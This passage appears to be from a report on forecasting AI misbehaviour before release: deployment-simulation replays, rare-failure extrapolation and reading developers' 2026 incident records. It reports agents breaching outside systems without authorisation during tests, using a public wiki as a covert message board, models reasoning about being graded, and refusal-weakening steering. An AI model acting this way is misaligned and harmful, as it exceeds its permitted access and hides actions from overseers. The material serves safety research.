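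In the published results for GPT-5.4, the simulated rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, but GPT-5.2's old rates have nearly the same correlation, 0.87. A forecaster can test how well the simulation predicts change by dividing the simulated and actual rates by the old rates, then correlating the logarithms of the two ratios. This correlation is only 0.39, but it rises to 0.73 without calculator hacking. The simulation therefore did contain useful information about change, but the very bad forecast for calculator hacking hid much of it.

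### Where the errors came from

The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, about a third of the actual rate. OpenAI had listed the behaviour as a category and had a grader for it, so neither narrow coverage nor the lack of a measure explains the error.

The researchers separated two possible sources of error. The replay might differ from the live product, for example because a tool responds differently, or the conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment might differ from those GPT-5.4's users went on to have. To measure the effect of the replay, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with its actual rate. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay. To measure the effect of the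 change in conversations, they compared this replay with the original forecast.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replica of the live product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed it. A better replay should improve later forecasts, but measuring the improvement will require a forecast for another release.

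Some of the errors were consistent. The simulated harassment rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 39, 29 and 37 per 100,000, while the actual rates were 70, 56 and 63, each 1.7 to 1.9 times the forecast. A forecaster who had noticed this after two releases could have raised the third forecast to 68. The same correction would not have worked for sexual content, because simulation overestimated the rate for GPT-5.1 and then underestimated the rate for GPT-5.2 by more than half.

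Replays are hardest for agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over the internet. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

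They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, its coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, that rose to 49.5 per cent, no better than guessing. Rates of misbehaviour in the replayed GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to those in real ones. The team then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but published no later measurements to check this.

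### Which conversations to replay

For GPT-5.4, the team replayed conversations from 11 December to 31 January, although the period it wanted to forecast began on 12 March. The sample therefore included the Christmas holidays and missed the six weeks before that period.

The researchers later favoured recent conversations because, in the median category, rates varied more within a deployment than from one model to the next. But they did not test this by repeating the forecasts with a shorter window.

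Chance, as well as changes to the system prompt, may account for some of the variation. The sample of 200,000 GPT-5 conversations covers almost 14 weeks, or about 15,000 conversations a week. If the weekly rates came from a sample of this size, a behaviour with a constant rate of 30 per 100,000 would appear about four times in an average week. Over 14 weeks, chance alone would typically produce one week with at most one case and another with about eight. Comparing those two weeks would suggest a large change even though the underlying rate had stayed the same.

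A large developer has enough traffic to draw 200,000 conversations from a single fortnight, so it does not need a long window only to reduce sampling error. It could replay one sample from the last two weeks and another from the same season a year earlier. The difference between the two resulting rates would give a rough idea of how much the forecast depends on the choice of window, and so on what users happen to be asking.

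### Whether models recognise the replay

Because the replayed conversations come from real users, they contain few of the features that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

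This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it considers whether it is being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched its chain of thought for reasoning about how others would oversee or grade it. They found such reasoning in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, 0.08 per cent of replayed ones, and between 0.8 and 76 per cent of conversations in the traditional tests. In the tests of scheming and cheating, a second model judged that this reasoning often strongly influenced what GPT-5.2 did.

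The model rarely said explicitly that its alignment was being tested, and did so less often in replays (0.007 per cent) than in real use (0.018 per cent). In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one commenter suggested that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspicious, and that replays without simulated tools contain fewer of them. If so, a replay could look more natural to the model than real use does.

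In these experiments, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues conversations that its predecessor began, and it might notice that the earlier replies are unlike its own. The close match between real and replayed traffic may therefore not hold for every new model. The match also has to hold for models that are better at hiding or leaving out their reasoning, which would be difficult to check with this method.

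### Public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

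The companion study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added two more OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the rates in real use. This figure has the same weakness as the 0.91, because a forecast can score well by identifying which behaviours are common. The study also ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by actual rate, which is more useful to someone choosing between models. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57.

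WildChat did worst on the six categories most closely related to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. Reweighting could give the longer conversations more influence, but it couldn't add sessions in which a model spends an hour editing files.

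Outsiders also can't usually see the chain of thought, which the graders use to detect several kinds of deception. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding it from the graders raised the average error for these categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it had the largest effect on concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader who sees only a confident answer has little way of knowing that the model was uncertain.

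Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge the responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an automated audit tool, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios to look for serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common faults such as made-up facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although another OpenAI model gave nearly the same ranking.

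### Use since the study

OpenAI uses deployment simulation to supplement its other tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, the method could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and that rare but severe failures need other methods. In September 2026 OpenAI was still using difficult requests from real traffic and attacks by human testers to assess GPT-6 Astra.

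Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also used simulation for Astra, replaying more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and found about half as many signs of serious misalignment as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A later count from Astra's real use would make this comparison more informative, since the earlier study found that the largest errors came from the replay itself.

As of early October 2026, no other laboratory appears to have published a replication or a test of the method on its own traffic. The evidence that simulation can forecast rates in real use therefore comes from one company's models, graders and private data. Later forecasts may also be harder to check, because OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from its reasoning and actions.

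## Extrapolating to failures too rare to appear in tests

Even a test that uses the right kind of conversation can be too small to contain the failure that matters. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations. A tester who samples 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, but a product that handles 10 million conversations a day will produce it about once a day. By the rule of three, a million clean conversations can't rule out a failure this rare. Without a larger sample, the tester has to learn more from each query than whether one answer to it was harmful.

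### Elicitation probability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. If one query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and another has 1 in a billion, a tester who samples each once will almost certainly see two harmless answers. But if users sent each query a million times, the first would produce about 1,000 harmful answers and the second probably none.

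The tester can measure this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. She can calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence without sampling, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and she can multiply the probabilities of the words in the sentence. If the three words of a short answer have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the answer has a probability of 0.001.

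Many requests that a model seems to handle safely have a small but measurable chance of producing a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

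An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers its mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. But the same judge flagged answers to only 18 per cent of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't account for most of the 74 per cent.

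### Extending a straight line

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a team based mainly at Anthropic used elicitation probabilities to forecast how risky the worst query in a large deployment would be. They first convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones. The score rises with p, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line can never produce an impossible forecast. Next, they take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 queries, for example, about one query in 1,000 should score as high as the highest. If S is the share of all queries that score above ψ, they fit the line

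log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print this last formula with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version derived here.

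Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001. For simplicity, this example uses two points instead of ten. The line through them has a slope of −8.0 and an intercept of −22.4.

| Number of queries | −log p | Score | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
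| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.006 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p by a quarter. With the sign as printed, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 0.98 instead of 0.006. The sign error is presumably only in the printed formula, because forecasts that high couldn't have been as accurate as the team reports.

The same line also forecasts how often a query will exceed a chosen level of risk. Here, about one query in 7 million would have an elicitation probability above 0.1. It also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer if users send n queries once each. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the riskiest 1 per cent would together produce 0.5 harmful answers on average, which means about a 40 per cent chance of at least one, compared with 2 per cent for the riskiest single query.

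Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, makes log S approximately linear for high scores. Jones and colleagues base this choice on an analogy with how a model's prediction error falls as training grows, which is suggestive but doesn't prove that the tail is Gumbel. The main support for the method is the accuracy of its forecasts.

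### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. Using four Claude models, they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries.

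The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method. An underestimate is usually the more dangerous error, because a developer who relies on it may release an unsafe model.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. That is surprisingly large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast will therefore probably be within a factor of ten, but has a substantial chance of being far off. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average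 error by 0.7 orders of magnitude.

These figures are for the probability of one exact sentence, which is much lower than the probability of getting a harmful answer of any kind. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled each query at least 100 times and counted every answer that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Testing alone would have given false reassurance in the cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but a later query did. The method predicted 75 per cent of these cases.

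The method's advantage was smaller in some tests of ordinary use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For individual questions, the method's average error in predicting the worst probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. But when the team combined answers to ten questions into one measure, the log-normal method did slightly better, with an average error of 0.06 compared with 0.07.

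### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

A tester needs about 10,000 answers to see one harmful answer to a query with an elicitation probability of 0.0001. That is too expensive to repeat for thousands of queries, which is why Jones and colleagues mostly used exact sentences. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then give each answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

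estimated risk = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (original probability / altered probability)

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in 5. The altered model gives it 2,000 times as often, so the tester counts each appearance as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. In 500 samples from the altered model, she would see it about 100 times, which counts as 0.05 harmful answers. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 0.0001 for the original model. If she had taken the 500 samples from the original model instead, she would have had a 95 per cent chance of never seeing the answer.

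Angell and colleagues make the altered model by changing the original's internal activity as it writes, a technique called activation steering. For harmful requests, they weaken the internal signal associated with refusing. If they weaken it too much, the altered model gives harmful answers that the original almost never would, and the estimate depends on a few answers with very large weights. They therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or switch back to the original after the first few words, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

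The method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is least informative for the rarest failures, because the team excluded queries whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answers. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 ordinary samples will contain none.

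*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares this estimator with a new one. The new method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to copy those that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the rest. It adjusts the answers' weights to keep the estimate unbiased. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples each, the importance-sampling estimates were off by 31, 44 and 129 per cent, and the new method's by 14, 16 and 26 per cent. Even the largest error is only slightly more than a factor of two, which is small compared with the typical error from extending the line.

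Importance sampling did worse in another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, on a failure that a small story-writing model produced about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples per run, importance sampling's estimates varied more from run to than those from ordinary sampling would have. Estimates from the best version of the new method varied less than those from ordinary sampling would have, but their standard deviation was still about one and a half times the estimate.

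The altered model is also specific to one definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition and reused the old samples, the importance-sampling estimate was 58 per cent too low, because the altered model had rarely produced the kinds of answer that newly counted as failures. Testers who change their grading instructions may therefore have to sample again.

### Ten points decide the fit

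The forecast depends entirely on the ten highest-scoring queries, and their exact rarity is unknown. It treats the highest score among 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,000 event, but the test may have included an unusually risky query by luck, or missed the sort of query that usually scores highest. Nine times out of ten, the true rarity of the top score is between 1 in 330 and 1 in 19,500.

In the worked example, suppose the first point is exact and only the second point's rarity is uncertain. If the query with a probability of 0.001 was really a 1-in-330 query, the line would be shallower and the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.17. If it was a 1-in-19,500 query, the forecast would be 0.002. Fitting ten points makes the line less dependent on the top one, but the other nine are uncertain too.

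Schwarzer and Niekum show that this kind of noise also makes ten-point forecasts too high on average, even when the tail is perfectly straight. A different way of assigning rarities to the ten scores can remove the bias but not the scatter. The bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than underestimated.

The trend may also change beyond the highest score observed. The ten highest scores in a test of 100 queries are only the top tenth, which may not be extreme enough to show how the rarest queries score. The forecast will be too low if scores among those queries rise faster than the fitted line, and too high if they level off.

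Testing for a bend takes far more than ten data points. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of a model's answers with and without random noise added to its input. With 2,000 prompts, an index of tail heaviness differed by 0.28 between the two versions, which would be a substantial effect if real. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The smaller samples had passed a standard check that the fitted curve matched the data, so passing such a check doesn't show that the estimated shape is right.

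Zhou's results give some support to the Gumbel assumption. The toxicity scores, expressed as probabilities, didn't fit the standard tail curves well. After he stretched the scale near 0 and 1, as the double logarithm also does, the scores for all four models he tested had tails close to the Gumbel pattern. But he measured how toxic single answers were, not how likely each query was to produce a toxic one.

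### Queries that the test didn't contain

The line describes only the kinds of query in the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model misbehave half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such query, so the line could give a worst-query risk of 0.02 for a deployment of 100,000. That deployment would contain about ten queries with the trick, each with an elicitation probability of 0.5. The test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so the forecast can be this wrong even without the shifts between testing and real use that bias other forecasts.

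Schwarzer and Niekum found large errors with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability, on any one prompt, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 prompts to the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was almost two orders of magnitude too low.

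Angell and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, estimated the risk of each version, and used 30 per cent of the versions to predict the worst risks among the other 70 per cent. If F is the share of test queries with a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. The split was random, so almost every request had versions in both sets. The second set was also little more than twice as large as the first, so the predictions required hardly any extrapolation.

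The rewording experiment also shows how much an elicitation probability can depend on phrasing. One request had a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, but a rewording with much the same meaning had a 45 per cent chance. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high (the winner's curse), so the team checked the results with fresh answers. With 100 attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original requests and 61 per cent of the riskiest rewordings.

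### Users who adapt

Jones and colleagues assume that users draw their queries independently from a fixed distribution, but someone trying to misuse a model can rephrase or repeat a request after a refusal. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once if she repeats it 1,000 times. If she posts a successful wording online, thousands of people may copy it. A query that was once very rare then becomes common, and a forecast based on its earlier frequency no longer applies. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive users or shifts in the query distribution.

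A developer can reduce the problem by including persistent attackers' queries in the test and updating the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which would show how close the model is to a failure before one happens. New queries would also show whether the line still fits. Monitoring works best for gradual changes, since a successful trick could spread within hours.

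Outsiders have fewer options, because activation steering requires access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need this access, and estimates how often ten open-weight models and two frontier models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The method uses artificially generated prompts, so the probabilities may be very different for real users.

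### Using the forecast

Before relying on the line, a developer can test it on existing queries. With 100,000 scored queries, the developer could fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the worst-query probability among the rest, and repeat this many times with different samples. This would show how widely the forecasts vary, but not whether the line holds beyond 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues' tests extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000 at most. In the worked example, extending the line from 1,000 queries to a billion would give a worst-query probability of 0.29, but that extrapolates by a factor of a million, far more than in those tests.

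How cautious an estimate should be depends on the consequences of overestimating and of underestimating. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. The method that tended to overestimate usually did worse when both kinds of error were penalized equally, but it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Some other methods often found no examples of the rare output and returned an estimate of exactly zero. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer an estimate that is usually too high, while one deciding which possible failures to investigate first would want the least biased estimates.

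Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the queries into a small set and a large one, and penalise the model when a line fitted to the small set misses the highest scores in the large one. To keep the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous, they use only adjustments that would lower a query's risk. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic WildChat prompts, where they used a version that changes the model less, the typical reduction for Qwen3-0.6B was a factor of about 3.

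## Reading a developer's incident record

Someone forecasting a company's safety incidents usually has only a few cases to go on. She can treat them much like test failures, except that a company has no fixed number of trials. An incident can happen at any time while the company's models are running, so she counts incidents per unit of exposure. The count is often wrong because it depends on who searched for incidents and what they published.

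### A forecast from three incidents

Suppose comparable developers average 1 incident per half-year, and that in the past half-year developer A had 3 incidents and developer B had none. Assume for now that all of them are equally active, so their half-year counts can be compared directly.

If a developer's incidents are independent and occur at a steady rate λ, the number in an exposure of T follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of seeing K incidents is then proportional to

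λ^K × e^(−λT)

The forecaster doesn't know λ, but she can describe how it varies among developers with a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities. The height of the curve is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

Multiplying the two expressions gives the posterior:

λ^(a+K−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + K in place of a and b + T in place of b. The mean of a gamma distribution is the first of these numbers divided by the second, so the forecast for the next half-year is

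(a + K) / (b + T)

The prior therefore has the same weight as an earlier record of *a* incidents in *b* half-years. If the forecaster gives the average of 1 the weight of two half-years, *a* and *b* are both 2. She then forecasts 5/3 (1.67) incidents for developer A and 2/3 (0.67) for developer B.

She can also calculate the chance of a clean half-year. If she knew the rate, the chance of no incidents in an exposure of t would be e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

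((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + K)

The chance of a half-year without incidents is (3/4)^5, or 24 per cent, for developer A and (3/4)^2, or 56 per cent, for developer B. If the forecaster had assumed that each developer's record showed its true incident rate, she would have forecast 5 per cent and 100 per cent.

As with failure rates, the weight of the prior is the average rate divided by the variance of the lasting rates. A weight of two half-years means that developers' lasting rates have a standard deviation of about 0.7 incidents. Too few companies build the most advanced models for anyone to estimate this spread precisely, so several weights are worth trying.

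| Weight of the prior, in half-years | Forecast for A | Chance of a clean half-year for A | Forecast for B | Chance of a clean half-year for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 20% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 24% | 0.67 | 56% |
| 8 | 1.22 | 31% | 0.89 | 43% |

The average can be out of date as well as uncertain. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. A forecaster who averaged such incidents over earlier years would have started with an estimate close to zero.

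### More activity, and incidents that come together

If both developers double their activity in the next half-year and their incident rates per unit of activity stay the same, the forecasts double to 3.33 incidents for A and 1.33 for B. The chance of a half-year with no incidents falls from 24 to 8 per cent for A and from 56 to 36 per cent for B.

The estimated rate also depends on past activity. Suppose A was already twice as active as a typical developer when it had its 3 incidents. Its exposure was then 2 units instead of 1, and its estimated rate is 5/4, or 1.25 incidents per unit, down from 1.67 in the first calculation. But if A stays as active, it will add another 2 units of exposure in the next half-year, so the forecast rises to 2.5 incidents. A large developer can therefore have more incidents than a small one even if its rate per unit of activity is lower.

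The best unit of exposure depends on where the incidents arise. Several of the 2026 cases happened during cybersecurity tests, which companies run many thousands of times, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For these incidents, the exposure is the number of high-risk test runs. The number of ChatGPT users would be a poor substitute, and so would the number of months if testing is growing quickly.

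Incidents may also share a cause. Suppose A's 3 incidents all came from one badly configured test environment, and incidents across the industry come in clusters of two on average. An average of 1 incident per half-year is then half a cluster per half-year, and the prior counts as 1 cluster in two half-years. A has had one cluster, so its forecast is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.67 clusters, which means 1.33 incidents. Its chance of a clean half-year is 56 per cent, more than twice the 24 per cent for independent incidents. If A does have an incident, however, the forecaster should expect others from the same cause.

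### The cases of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies reached external computer systems without authorisation while the companies or their contractors were training or testing them. In several cases the testers had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Three of the cases in the table involve Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, and one involves the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

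| Developer | What happened | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations in Irregular's tests | April to July | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Agents used other people's exposed credentials at Hugging Face | 13 and 26 May | Some signs around 26 May | 26 August |
| OpenAI | Agents used a German wiki as a message board | 24 May to 22 June | Not stated | Early September, by outside researchers |
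| OpenAI | Agents breached Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI | A model breached one website in Irregular's tests | Not stated | By 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Models exceeded the limits of an AISI test | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta | A model breached one company in Irregular's tests | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
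| OpenAI | Agents acted without authorisation on the sites of more than 100 organisations | Various | Review since July | From 25 September |

In the July breach, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own tests. OpenAI's technical report also covers the use of exposed credentials in May. An internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access around that time, and OpenAI now says early signals could have led to an earlier response.

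SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator of the wiki noticed the agents' traffic in June and started deleting it. It also reports that visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site on 21 June and that the editing stopped the next day. When the case became public, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of it, according to Fortune (2026).

Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that at least two of the victims of Anthropic's three breaches had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them. OpenAI (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned events in the AISI test, 2 involving its GPT-5.6 Sol model and 17 involving another laboratory's models. Anthropic has said that its Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

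Meta's case became public on 5 August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Google has also acknowledged unauthorised access by its models. According to *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide), Google traced the problem to a misconfigured test environment left connected to the internet.

The final row of the table may overlap with others, because it counts organisations that OpenAI notified, not separate incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported the total on 2 October. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that the organisations include four Australian government bodies, and 24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява*, citing the BBC, adds the US Census Bureau, the Department of Education and the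 Securities and Exchange Commission. The cases vary greatly in seriousness, because in many of them the agents reached only public information.

### Incidents that stay hidden for months

Disclosure took anywhere from days to months in these cases. OpenAI disclosed the July breach of Hugging Face eight days after it ended, but the public learned of the wiki about three and a half months after the agents' first edit. Anthropic's earliest breach did not become public for at least three months. A forecaster who judged Anthropic on 15 July would have counted none of its three breaches, but by the end of the month would have counted all three, even though the company's conduct in April had not changed.

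Disclosures also prompt other disclosures. Anthropic says that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach led it to search its own tests, and it published the results nine days after that account appeared. Five of the eight cases in the table became public between 16 July and 5 August. A chart of incidents by the date they were reported would show a sudden rise in summer, though several of them had begun in spring.

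Incident databases can add to this effect. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is dated 1 September but describes events from April to July. A forecaster who groups entries by date could place an April breach in September. She should record the event's date separately from the entry's date, and check whether two entries describe the same event.

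Published accounts change after the first announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes corrections that both companies made in September. Outside researchers also found more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached, and Fortune (2026) put the number at 12. A count copied in August would therefore have been too low even for incidents that were already public.

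### One contractor, several companies

Ofonagoro (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI also says Irregular told it of related incidents involving other laboratories in the same environment.

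These cases are weaker evidence about the industry than three independent failures would be, because one contractor's mistake exposed several companies' models to the internet. Fixing that mistake should lower all of those companies' incident rates at once. The companies still share some responsibility. Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

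The shared cause is less useful for explaining differences between developers. A company that didn't hire Irregular avoided this problem, but its own safeguards may have been no better. A forecaster can count shared failures separately from those that arose within a company, using the first count to forecast the whole industry and mostly the second to compare developers.

### What counts as one incident

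OpenAI's total for 2026 could be 6, more than 80 or more than 100, depending on the unit. OpenAI appears in six rows of the table. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to a lawsuit California filed on 16 November, the company told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 outside organisations. These figures count different things, so a forecaster can't divide any of them by Anthropic's three breached organisations to work out how many times worse OpenAI is.

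Definitions also affect what people report. The OECD entry classes Anthropic's breaches as an incident because the harm had happened and the AI systems had a central role in it. A near miss would not meet that description. OpenAI treated the wiki case as a matter for research instead of security. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically reported misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) in research publications. It added that in 2026 misalignment had begun to have new kinds of effects outside the company.

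On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for deciding which cases to disclose, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. If the framework leads OpenAI to publish cases it would once have kept for research papers, its incident count will rise even if its agents behave no worse. A forecaster comparing the periods before and after September would have to apply the same definition of an incident to both.

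### Developers that search harder

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One searches its logs and publishes eight, while the other publishes two. The first looks four times as bad, and a customer who avoids it chooses the company that finds or discloses fewer incidents. If customers and governments react this way, companies have a reason not to look for incidents.

Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expects the review to take months. Some of the growth in OpenAI's incident record must come from this review. But a high count does not prove candour. Outside researchers found the wiki case, and California says that OpenAI gave the state's attorney general a higher number than it has made public. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every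 major laboratory has identified.

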